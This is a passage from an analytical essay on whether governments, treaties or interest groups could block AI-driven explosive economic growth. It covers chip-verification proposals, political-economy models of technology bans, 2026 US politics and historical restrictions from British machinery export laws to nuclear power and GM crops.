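A developer could try to limit misuse of a published model by leaving dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of its training data. Even if that worked, people could still use the model for ordinary work, which matters much more for the economy. If an open-weight model reached human level, a government could no longer keep the software from other countries by restricting its own developers.

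If the hardware were available, a lag of four to ten months would delay growth by about the same amount of time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a market where closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models later make those tasks much cheaper. The lag might grow if the leading developers stopped, because the developers behind them would have nobody to learn from once they had caught up. A country with free model weights but few chips could run only a small digital workforce.

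### What an international agreement would have to verify

So few companies make the chips that an agreement among the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could keep new ones from almost everyone else. This is the best reply to Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that a block needs nearly global coordination, but it doesn't show that the coordination would last. If each of the five had a 1% chance of leaving the agreement in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stayed for thirty years would be 22%.

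The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The proposed agreement would limit the number of operations used to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect. MIRI wants any halt to be able to last for decades. The problems it still has to explore include evasion by signatories and by groups outside their reach.

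*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes rules for dealing with countries that do not join. Only members could own or operate certain AI chips, and members would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence research in non-member countries.

The parts of such an agreement differ greatly in how hard they are to check:

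- **New chips.** Inspectors at a handful of factories could count them as they were made.
- **Existing chips.** Cottier and Bye found the busy buildings at Horinger by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images. But their estimate of its computing power ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and small sites would be much harder to find.
- **What the chips do.** Inspectors would need access to the machines or reliable monitoring devices. In a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI development from dangerous development.
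- **Research.** A new algorithm can fit on a few pages, and one that cut the cost of training would weaken every limit based on computing power.

According to the draft, it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but would become less effective as AI progressed. The draft also says that governments do not yet have the political will. Shulman warned of the same problem, since governments would need to set up chip tracking years before they used it, and by then AI might be improving too quickly for them to negotiate. Among the 2026 proposals, AI company employees ask in their open letter for help developing such tools, while the AI Futures Project wants a deal with China.

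These proposals mainly limit training and research. An agreement to limit growth would also have to control the total stock of chips or monitor how many chips companies used to run models. Such a limit would be harder to justify to the public, because the same chips might be running hospitals and power grids.

### Human-level and superhuman AI

Explosive growth is easier to prevent with human-level AI than with superhuman AI, because each human-level copy adds only about as much as another worker. A secret data centre with 100,000 H100s might run 1.5 million digital workers, equal to about 0.04% of the world's workforce. It could make its owners rich without noticeably affecting gross world product. A superhuman system on the same hardware might invent a cheaper way to make chips, or weapons that no other country could resist. A restriction could therefore still work if inspectors missed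 many small groups using human-level AI, but it might fail if they missed even one group with superhuman AI.

There would also be less temptation to abandon a shared restriction if AI turned out to be worth less than the models predict. Erdil and Besiroglu note that governments would then find it easier to regulate. They think more capable AI would weaken many obstacles at once, because it would be better at finding ways around them.

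On the other hand, human-level AI is less frightening than superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) bases its case for an agreement on the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. People who accept that claim might give up enormous wealth to prevent the catastrophe, but they would have less reason to give up the wealth that human-level AI could bring, unless they expected it to lead to something more powerful. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, makes that connection and would also prohibit the premature development of human-level AI.

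Human-level AI could do much of the research needed to develop more capable AI. To allow human-level AI but nothing more capable, governments would have to control how researchers used it, which is harder than counting chips. Even if they succeeded, they would not block explosive growth, because firms could still run more copies of the human-level AI.

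## Who gains from blocking AI and who loses

Even if every other country respected a restriction on AI, it would last only while enough people at home wanted it. Since the 1990s economists have tried to explain why societies forbid technologies that would make them richer. Some blame voters, others organised workers, and others rulers who fear losing power.

### Voters with skills to protect

*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models an economy in which people work for three periods and a majority vote in each period decides whether to allow the next technology. Anyone who works with the same technology for two periods can manage it in the third. Managers earn more when more young people work for them, so they lose money when the young leave to learn a newer technology. The young always vote for the new technology because it raises their lifetime pay. Older workers who never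 specialised also vote for it because it draws away competitors for their jobs.

If a share m of each generation trains for management, the votes in a growing economy are

3 − 2m in favour, 2m against

The economy therefore grows as long as m is below three quarters. In a stagnant economy, everyone has learned the same old technology. The young want to switch to a new one, the old do not, and the middle-aged decide the outcome. The same economy can grow forever or stagnate forever depending on the skills people start with, even when each new technology is more than twice as productive as the last.

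Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996) found a long cycle instead in a later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*. People who profited from the last innovation have enough influence to ban the next one, and the ban ends only as they leave the economy. If the ban lasted a working lifetime of about forty years, it would be long enough to block explosive growth rather than merely delay it.

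Workers in cognitive occupations have the most to lose from AI that can do office work, and they make up 62.4% of American workers. If m were 62.4%, the vote would be 58% to 42% in favor of AI. But this result depends on young workers, who in the model can build careers on the new technology, and AI that does the work itself may offer them no such careers. If young cognitive workers voted with their older colleagues, the vote would be 62% to 38% against AI. The model also leaves out retired people, who have no jobs to lose and would benefit from cheaper care.

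### Workers who control an industry's labour

A small group can block a technology without majority support if it controls work that an industry needs. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) argues that poor countries are poor because they use inferior technologies and use them inefficiently. It studies an arrangement that makes one group the only seller of its services to every firm using a particular production process. The paper estimates that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output with no more labour or capital.

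The group gains from inefficiency only if customers keep buying when prices are high. Suppose that a new method makes each worker a times as productive, wages stay the same and prices fall in line with costs. The number of jobs then changes by a factor of

a^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If productivity rises tenfold and ε is 0.5, two thirds of the jobs disappear. If ε is 1.5, the number of jobs triples. Workers therefore have a reason to resist when ε is below 1. For American health care, a well-known RAND experiment in the 1970s put it at about 0.2. But the formula assumes that every unit of output still needs some human work. If AI did all of it, workers would have reason to resist however much sales grew.

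Herrendorf and Teixeira (2003), in *Monopoly Rights Can Reduce Income Big Time*, describe the cotton mills of India and Japan. Output per worker started at similarly low levels in both countries, but between 1920 and 1938 it tripled in Japan and stagnated in India. Japanese mills mostly employed young women who stayed for a few years and had no unions, and each worker came to run more machines. Indian mill workers had strong unions and were mostly men who expected to stay for life. The Bombay region alone had about 1,000 strikes between the wars, most of them against changes that would have raised productivity and cut jobs.

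When Herrendorf and Teixeira added capital to the model, monopoly rights reduced income by a factor of 10.8, compared with 2.7 without capital. The effect is larger because the protected workers make capital goods, so their inefficiency makes machines more expensive for every other industry. The monopolies lower the level of income but not its growth rate. Even so, the loss is large enough to cancel about nine years of growth at 30% a year. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that monopoly rights explain all of the extra cost of capital goods in poor countries.

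For AI, some protected groups matter much more than others. Workers who kept automation out of therapy would mainly make therapy more expensive, but electricians and builders who kept it out of the construction of power stations and data centres would raise the cost of AI for everyone.

### What a ban costs the government that grants it

In *For Sale*, Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee (2004) treat protection as something workers buy. In their model, the skilled workers in each industry offer the government bribes to ban a new technology and keep out imports made with it. The government cares about both national output and its own income. If it values a dollar of bribes as much as three dollars of output, it will accept a ban that costs the country $1 billion for a little over $330 million in bribes.

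Skilled workers can organise because they can bar non-payers from working in the industry. People who would benefit from the new technology can't exclude non-payers in this way, so each leaves the others to pay, which economists call free riding. A rule that costs each of 260 million American adults $40 a year could be worth more than $10,000 a year to each of a million licence holders, and only the licence holders would have much reason to hire a lobbyist.

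Bridgman and colleagues find that protection against new technologies increases when each is only slightly better than the last, because the government then gives up little output by banning it. Banning a very productive technology would sacrifice much more output, which supports the view that governments would not forgo the gains from human-level AI. In the early years, however, while AI added little to output, governments would still lose little by blocking it.

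Their account of who can organise also fits AI poorly. A few developers and chipmakers would receive much of the gain from AI, so they have good reason to fund their own lobbying. This lobbying can offset some of the advantage licensed professions have over ordinary consumers.

### Rulers who fear being replaced

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that political elites may block innovation that would make their country richer, because it can erode the advantages that keep them in power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. Elites are unlikely to block development when they face strong political competition or when they are highly entrenched, and more likely to block it between these extremes.

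Suppose that staying in office is worth 100 to a ruler today and would be worth 150 in an economy with AI. An entrenched ruler has a 95% chance of staying in office either way, so allowing AI is worth 142.5 and blocking it is worth 95. A ruler who faces competitive elections has a 50% chance after allowing AI but only a 30% chance after blocking it, because voters punish the loss of income. This ruler also does better by allowing AI, which is worth 75, than by blocking it, which is worth 30. But a ruler with a 90% chance after blocking AI and a 50% chance after allowing it would block it, because 90 is more than 75.

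AI might strengthen a government's hold on power, unlike the factories and railways that threatened earlier elites. It could monitor opponents and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. A government that used AI this way would restrict the uses that helped its opponents and encourage the rest, much as China already screens public chatbots but not companies' internal use of AI.

An elected government might also fear the AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) imagines developers absorbing a large part of the world economy and gaining the power to punish a country by cutting off essential software. But governments in this scenario make the companies part of the security state rather than shut them down. Officials who fear a company's power could gain more by controlling its AI than by banning it.

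### Why protected work becomes more valuable

As AI makes most goods cheap, people spend more of their income on whatever the law reserves for humans. The next table uses the bottleneck formula to show how quickly this could happen. It assumes that a tenth of tasks are reserved, no new workers can enter them, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the protected workers receive everything people spend on their tasks. The last column compares output with what it would be if AI did the reserved tasks equally well.

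| Rise in input to open tasks | Rise in total output | Share of income going to protected workers | Rise in each protected worker's income | Output lost to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | None | None |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 18% | 3.3 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% | 28 times | 47% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% | 84 times | 91% |

A profession with 28 times its old income would have a lot to defend and plenty of money to defend it with. But the cost to everyone else also rises. In the tenfold case, other people's total income is 2.8 times what it was before AI. In the hundredfold case, it is 16% lower than before AI because they must spend nearly everything on the reserved tasks. They would be most of the electorate, and they would have a much stronger reason to overcome free riding than people who each lose $40 a year.

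The largest figures would probably never occur, since governments would cap doctors' fees or license more doctors long before incomes rose 84-fold. Admitting more people would also change the politics. If anyone could move into the reserved work, displaced workers would take it up and share in the gains, and most people who lived on wages might come to depend on the restriction. Each of them would have less money at stake than a member of a small, closed profession, but together they could form a majority of voters.

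### Whether the losers could be paid

The total gain from lifting a restriction is larger than the protected workers' loss, so the winners could in principle compensate them in full and still be better off. In the tenfold case, preserving the protected workers' income would take 28% of output once AI did everything, slightly more than the share all levels of American government now collect in taxes. Everyone else would still have almost three times as much as under the restriction. In the hundredfold case, the payments would take only 8% of output. Compensation is therefore hardest to afford partway through the transition, when protected incomes have risen a long way but total output is still limited.

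An employer can sometimes compensate workers who lose from a new technology. *Bigger is Better* (Desmet and Parente, 2006) considers workers whose skills lose value when their firm adopts a better method. The firm earns enough extra profit to make up their lost wages, and so end their resistance, only if lower prices bring in many new customers. This is more likely in larger markets, where customers have more alternatives and sales are therefore more sensitive to price. In the West of England, mill workers violently resisted machines for cleaning and mixing wool from 1791, but gave up about four years later, when a trade boom brought more orders than they could fill by hand. State licensing makes it harder for firms that adopt AI to compensate workers, because it divides a national market for legal or medical services into fifty smaller ones.

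Governments would have to pay where employers can't. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2017), in *Robots Are Us*, find that redistribution can keep smart machines from making later generations poorer if it is closely tailored to people's skills and ages. Blunter policies, such as forcing companies to make their technology open source, can make matters worse. Tailoring would be difficult because a government would have to decide what a 30-year-old accountant, for example, would have earned over a career that no longer exists, and every profession would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

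Governments must also be able to collect the money. *Building Blocks for Barriers to Riches* (Kocherlakota 2001) examines a technology that makes cars cheaply but has a large fixed cost. If the government can make everyone contribute, society adopts the technology however unequally the gains are divided. If people can refuse to pay, only car buyers cover the cost. A privileged group can then take its share of the gains only through high car prices, which reduce sales until the technology is no longer worth adopting. A monopoly that owns the technology will adopt it if everyone is a shareholder, but not if only a small fraction of people are.

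The United States can tax incomes, so this obstacle is smaller there than in the poor farming countries Kocherlakota had in mind. It is more serious between countries. If American developers automated the work of Indian programmers, India could not tax most of the profits, and no government would be obliged to pay the programmers. India might then find it easier to ban the AI than to arrange compensation.

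### Why workers might not believe the promise

Workers would have to give up their protection before receiving most of the compensation, and by then they could no longer threaten to withhold their labour. Krusell and Rios-Rull leave compensation out of their model partly because governments cannot reliably commit to future payments. Suppose a worker now earns $100,000 a year and could earn $30,000 in another job if AI took over. An offer of $150,000 a year is worth accepting only if the worker thinks there is at least a 58% chance that the government will keep paying, and a cautious worker would want a higher chance than that.

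American workers have some reason to doubt that compensation for jobs lost to AI would last. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs to imports, but let it lapse in 2022, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new groups of workers. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have often paid less than the original formula required. Social Security has lasted much longer, probably because so many voters receive it or expect to.

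Carvalho gives a reason to think promises about AI would be even less reliable. Elites have accepted public education and welfare states partly because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines could do both jobs, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income for the people the machines had replaced. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. Workers who took even a small chance of it seriously might refuse an offer that looked generous.

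A government could make its promise to compensate workers more believable by paying them in advance or by giving people shares in AI companies. Shares would also give their owners a reason to oppose restrictions on AI. But a later government could tax or confiscate the shares, and poor people might sell theirs early. Neither method makes compensation completely secure, so some workers would still prefer a law that protects their jobs to a payment for losing them.

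### American politics in 2026

An AP-NORC survey from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that most American adults held that view. This is weak evidence that they would support a block lasting decades, because people can want more time to adjust without wanting to give up the gains from AI. In 2026 those gains were still too small for most voters to notice.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and noted that any AI bill would still need President Trump's signature.

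Not all of these campaign issues would lead to restrictions on growth. A law to protect children could leave AI free to do nearly all paid work. Opposition to data centres is a bigger threat to growth because every user of AI needs them, but local opponents mostly want them built elsewhere or powered differently. Job losses give voters the most direct reason to reserve tasks for humans.

The evidence on jobs is disputed. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The study suggested AI as a possible cause. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

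AI is unlikely to explain all of this. The decline began when few firms used AI, and higher interest rates or heavy hiring during the pandemic could have caused part of it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, equivalent to a little over 2 million jobs. AI could account for the whole gap only if about two thirds of that use had replaced workers, but even in the modest scenario for 2030, that share is half.

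Voters may still blame AI for a lack of hiring, which affects young people most. In Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, the young always support new technology. If they blamed AI for keeping them from starting a career, it would lose the supporters most needed to win the vote.

Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in the elections and the groups that favoured safety did well. This suggests that AI companies cannot avoid regulation simply by spending on elections. It is weaker evidence about whether they could block job protections, because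 the safety groups were not campaigning to keep AI out of the workplace.

### Pressures to allow AI

Governments would lose revenue by blocking AI. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. The federal government collects about 17% of GDP in taxes. If that share held, its extra revenue would equal 5.5% of GDP without AI, nearly the size of its recent deficits. The real gain would probably be smaller, because most federal taxes fall on wages and other personal income, while AI would shift income towards company profits. The scenario's 11.9% unemployment rate would also increase spending on benefits.

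Rivalry with other states also gives a government reason not to block AI, but it does not require opening every profession to AI. A country could use AI to design weapons and run arms factories while forbidding it to treat patients. Military competition is therefore a stronger argument against limits on chips, energy and manufacturing than against licensing rules for therapists.

Patients themselves might oppose those rules. They usually leave campaigning to others, as other consumers do, but a fatal disease gives people a strong reason to organise. AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. If AI produced promising treatments that were stuck in trials, patients would probably demand similar changes. Cheaper legal advice or accounting would benefit far more people,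 but few would protest to get it.

### Whether workers would keep their political power

Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about whether workers would be able to defend restrictions. Besiroglu feared that AI would weaken democracy because workers would lose their means of pressure. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and companies could build data centres far from cities, where they would be harder to sabotage. Besiroglu regretted this possibility and thought it hard to be confident about the politics either way.

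Clancy's objection applies here too: Besiroglu assumes that AI will be powerful, which is the point in dispute. If training data proved harder to gather than Besiroglu expected, or another bottleneck held AI back, workers would keep their value and influence.

Workers can resist AI more effectively if the law protects their jobs before AI takes them. Those who lose their jobs first also lose the wages that pay for unions and campaigns. Workers whose tasks are already reserved by law become harder to do without as AI improves. In the tenfold example, they earn more than half of all income and could stop most of the economy by striking. Besiroglu's argument therefore applies best to office work that AI can take over without anyone's permission, and least well to the licensed professions. In a democracy, displaced office workers could still use their votes to demand protection for whatever work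 remained.

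## What happened when other technologies were restricted

Workers and governments restricted technologies long before AI, sometimes for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu find little in this history to suggest that anyone could block explosive growth. They call the record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold "sparse", because people have developed few, if any, such technologies. Their nearest examples are the farming methods of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, such as the steam engine and the spinning jenny. They know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have substantially reduced the growth that followed, rather than only delaying it.

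Even if both revolutions count as failed attempts at restriction, two failures are too few to show whether restriction can work. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. After two failures, the next attempt's estimated chance of success is (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. That fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view that a block is unlikely, but 25% is well above zero. Technologies with smaller benefits provide many more cases, though they are less like AI.

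### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed ten major laws to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported, according to Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973). The 1695 law covered the stocking frame, a knitting machine. According to tradition, Elizabeth I had refused its inventor a patent a century earlier because it would ruin hand knitters. During the wars with France, anyone who recruited an artisan to work abroad risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported a machine risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the machine.

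About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers still went to live in France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, introduced the spinning jenny there and received a title for services to industry. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder, and later spun cotton in Rhode Island. Other people shipped machines in parts, under false descriptions or with Channel fishermen. Smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*.

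Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to show that Britain's restrictions on artisan emigration and machinery exports became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but controlled machinery exports until 1843. Between those years, exporters applied for 2,098 licences, and the Board refused only about a tenth of them.

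Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion that England "failed to meaningfully slow" the spread of its technology is stronger than the evidence supports. British ironmaking was probably about 35 years ahead of French ironmaking in 1817, after a century of emigration and smuggling. War, expensive coal and cheap labour could explain most of that gap, but England's bans may have added to it.

Parliament was trying to keep the machines for British manufacturers, not to prevent growth. The laws were therefore more like America's export controls on chips than a worldwide limit on AI, and they show how people get around a restriction rather than whether a country would give up its own growth. Like the chip controls, trade barriers sometimes helped the countries they shut out. French regions that built up more cotton spinning during the Napoleonic wars, when British goods could hardly reach them, still had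 more productive firms 30 years later.

Lack of know-how slowed the spread of machines more than customs officers did. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague could not put it together, even though he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a less advanced machine. Four decades later, London's engineers thought foreigners could copy British textile machines from drawings, while Manchester's manufacturers thought that even a model would not be enough.

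Copying an AI model doesn't take the skill that building a spinning mule did, because the copy works exactly as well as the original. Making advanced chips takes far more skill, and governments are better at enforcing export controls than they were in 1800. Many foreign firms now obey American restrictions for fear of penalties. Britain's failure is therefore a better guide to restricting software than to restricting hardware.

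### Guilds and machine-breakers

Workers who opposed machines wanted nobody to use them, much like a profession that asks the law to keep AI out. Their longest success was against the ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once. Ribbon makers in Leiden won limits on it in the 1620s, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout the Empire in 1685. A later emperor repeated the ban in 1719, which suggests people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

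The emperor's ban on the ribbon loom lasted about 80 years in parts of Germany, but the industry moved elsewhere. The Swiss city of Basel, which was outside his control, had allowed the loom since about 1670 and became one of Europe's main producers of ribbon.

Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their wages and jobs, destroyed machines across the Midlands and the north. The government opposed them, sending about 12,000 soldiers and making machine-breaking punishable by death. In 1816 Luddites wrecked more than 50 lace machines belonging to John Heathcoat in Loughborough, and he moved the business to Devon. Moving was well worthwhile because his machine made 1,000 meshes a minute, while a lacemaker could make five by hand.

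Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in southern England. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because many farmers did without the machines for years. The machines had saved those farmers little money, because labour was so cheap in winter. The lace and threshing cases suggest that the same tactics can hold back a machine that brings a gain of a few per cent, but not one that multiplies output two hundredfold.

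### Nuclear power

Several rich democracies have restricted nuclear power for decades, mostly without a treaty. In the United States, it became too expensive to build. Plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, while French costs rose much less.

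The accident cannot explain all of this. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* looks at 48 American reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Costs rose by 190% over that period. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found a rise of 15–20% between March 1967 and March 1968. Wages and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of that rise. The rest came from higher interest, longer schedules, changing safety requirements and money set aside for further changes.

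Tighter rules were therefore raising costs before the accident, but so were other things, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase, practically the entire rise, to safety oversight. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote the AEI article, also thinks the increase "reflected policy choice". MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* covers 50 years of construction and attributes only some of the excess to safety rules. It also reports that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although repetition usually lowers an industry's costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers.

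If rules caused half of an elevenfold cost increase in proportional terms, they multiplied costs by about 3.3 (the square root of 11). If they caused a third, the multiple was about 2.2 (the cube root). Even a 2.2-fold increase would make most power companies choose coal or gas.

Comparing nuclear construction costs across countries should help to separate the effect of policy from that of the technology, but researchers dispute those figures too. For *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, two Breakthrough Institute researchers and a colleague collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In South Korea, for example, costs fell. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused them of using data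 selectively, ignoring problems with the French figures and leaving out interest.

Interest matters because slow construction is itself a cost. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, interest multiplies the cost by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 8% interest, financing multiplies the construction cost of a plant by 1.23 if it takes five years to build and by 1.93 if it takes fifteen. If construction cost rises elevenfold while the build time grows from five years to fifteen, the total cost rises 17-fold. Rules that delay a project can therefore make it unaffordable even if they require no extra concrete or steel.

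Politics had a lot to do with the tighter rules. Until the 1970s, a close alliance of power companies, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee ran American nuclear policy. New campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke it up, according to *Uranium Triangle* (2022). AI Impacts adds that the restrictions made themselves harder to reverse. Until about 1970, costs fell by a steady fraction each time the world's nuclear capacity doubled. When companies built fewer plants, they stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive. AI developers depend less on customers for this kind of learning because they can experiment on their own computers.

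However, the potential gains from nuclear power were far smaller than the growth expected from AI. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so reactors that halved its price would have made the country roughly 1% richer. Countries could also use coal and gas instead. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, but it has kept some of the benefits of nuclear power by buying electricity from France, which gets most of its own from nuclear plants.

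### Crops, aircraft and embryos

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops have also lasted for decades. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for about six years. In 2015 it let member states ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. European farmers now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. At its peak in 2013 it covered about 150,000 hectares, under 2% of the EU's maize. In the United States, GM varieties make up more than 90% of the maize, cotton and soybeans.

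In 2014, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops raised yields by an average of 22% and farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones. Farming is about 1.5% of the EU's economy, so raising all farm output by 22% would add only about 0.3% to GDP. The EU also still uses GM crops. It imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year as animal feed, most of it from GM plants.

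Restrictions on GM crops reduced the worldwide benefit as well as moving production. In 2023 the economists Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimated that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4% more farmland to grow what it did in 2019. They also estimated that bans had limited the worldwide gain to a third of its potential, so without bans the saving might have been about 10%. Several African governments kept GM crops out partly because they feared losing European customers. Large importers can therefore spread a restriction well beyond their borders, at least when the product is easy to test for. A European company would find it much harder to tell whether AI had produced an imported machine or piece of software.

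American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. Concorde could still fly over oceans, and from 1976 until 2003 it crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but only two airlines bought it. Both fuel costs and the ban hurt Concorde, and the ban also closed routes whose revenue might have funded a cheaper or quieter successor. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban within 180 days and write a noise standard to replace it.

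That was 52 years after the ban began. Airlines could not avoid the ban by flying elsewhere, because a flight from New York to Los Angeles has to use American airspace. But airlines make up less than 1% of the American economy and ordinary jets were a good substitute, so few people had much reason to fight the ban.

Restrictions on human cloning have come closest to complete success. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and dozens of countries soon outlawed cloning people. Three decades later, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. At least one scientist has defied restrictions on germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, and a third child followed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis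 and colleagues found in 2020 that 96 countries had policies relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it.

Many laboratories have the skills to edit an embryo, so the restriction depends on scientists' careers, journals and funding, on the criminal law, and on widespread revulsion, rather than on scarce equipment. People also give up little by obeying it for now. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos, and a child edited for intelligence would take about twenty years to produce anything. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu added gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, to the technologies that regulation had arguably slowed. None of these technologies offered an investor or a government a large return within a few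 years, whereas human-level AI would.

### Nuclear weapons

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because they think AI would tempt governments as nuclear weapons did. Governments gave up cheap electricity fairly easily, but were much less willing to give up a weapon that their rivals might have.

Arms control has had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. States have pursued or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog. Many of these countries had the money and the engineers to continue, though some had an American promise of protection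 in place of their own weapons.

But even limiting AI to as few countries as have nuclear weapons would not prevent explosive growth. The nine nuclear powers produce about 55% of the world's output. If only they used AI and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 2%, the world economy would grow by about 17% in the first year and more than 20% in the third, and its growth rate would keep rising towards 30%. An agreement to block explosive growth would have to bind the leading AI powers first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 stopped weapons from spreading to more countries, but it set no date for the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm.

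Nuclear weapons deter enemies without being used, and no country has used one in war since 1945. AI, however, adds to output only when people use it, so a government that agreed to keep its AI in reserve would lose nearly all the economic benefit, though it could still keep the military one.

Governments once discussed restricting the nuclear powers themselves. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of uranium and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy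 the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

If that is right, a proposal by the leading AI country to freeze everyone's progress will look like an attempt to keep its lead. Rivals might accept a freeze more readily if they had nearly caught up, but by then more countries would have to agree. Spying also limits how long a lead can last. In another work in Hatz's review, Toby Ord points out that Soviet agents got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy, and he expects AI's main ideas to leak in the same way.

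Hatz also lists reasons to doubt the whole comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree more about its dangers. Most of these differences make AI harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. The main similarity that makes restriction easier is that both need a scarce physical input, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI.

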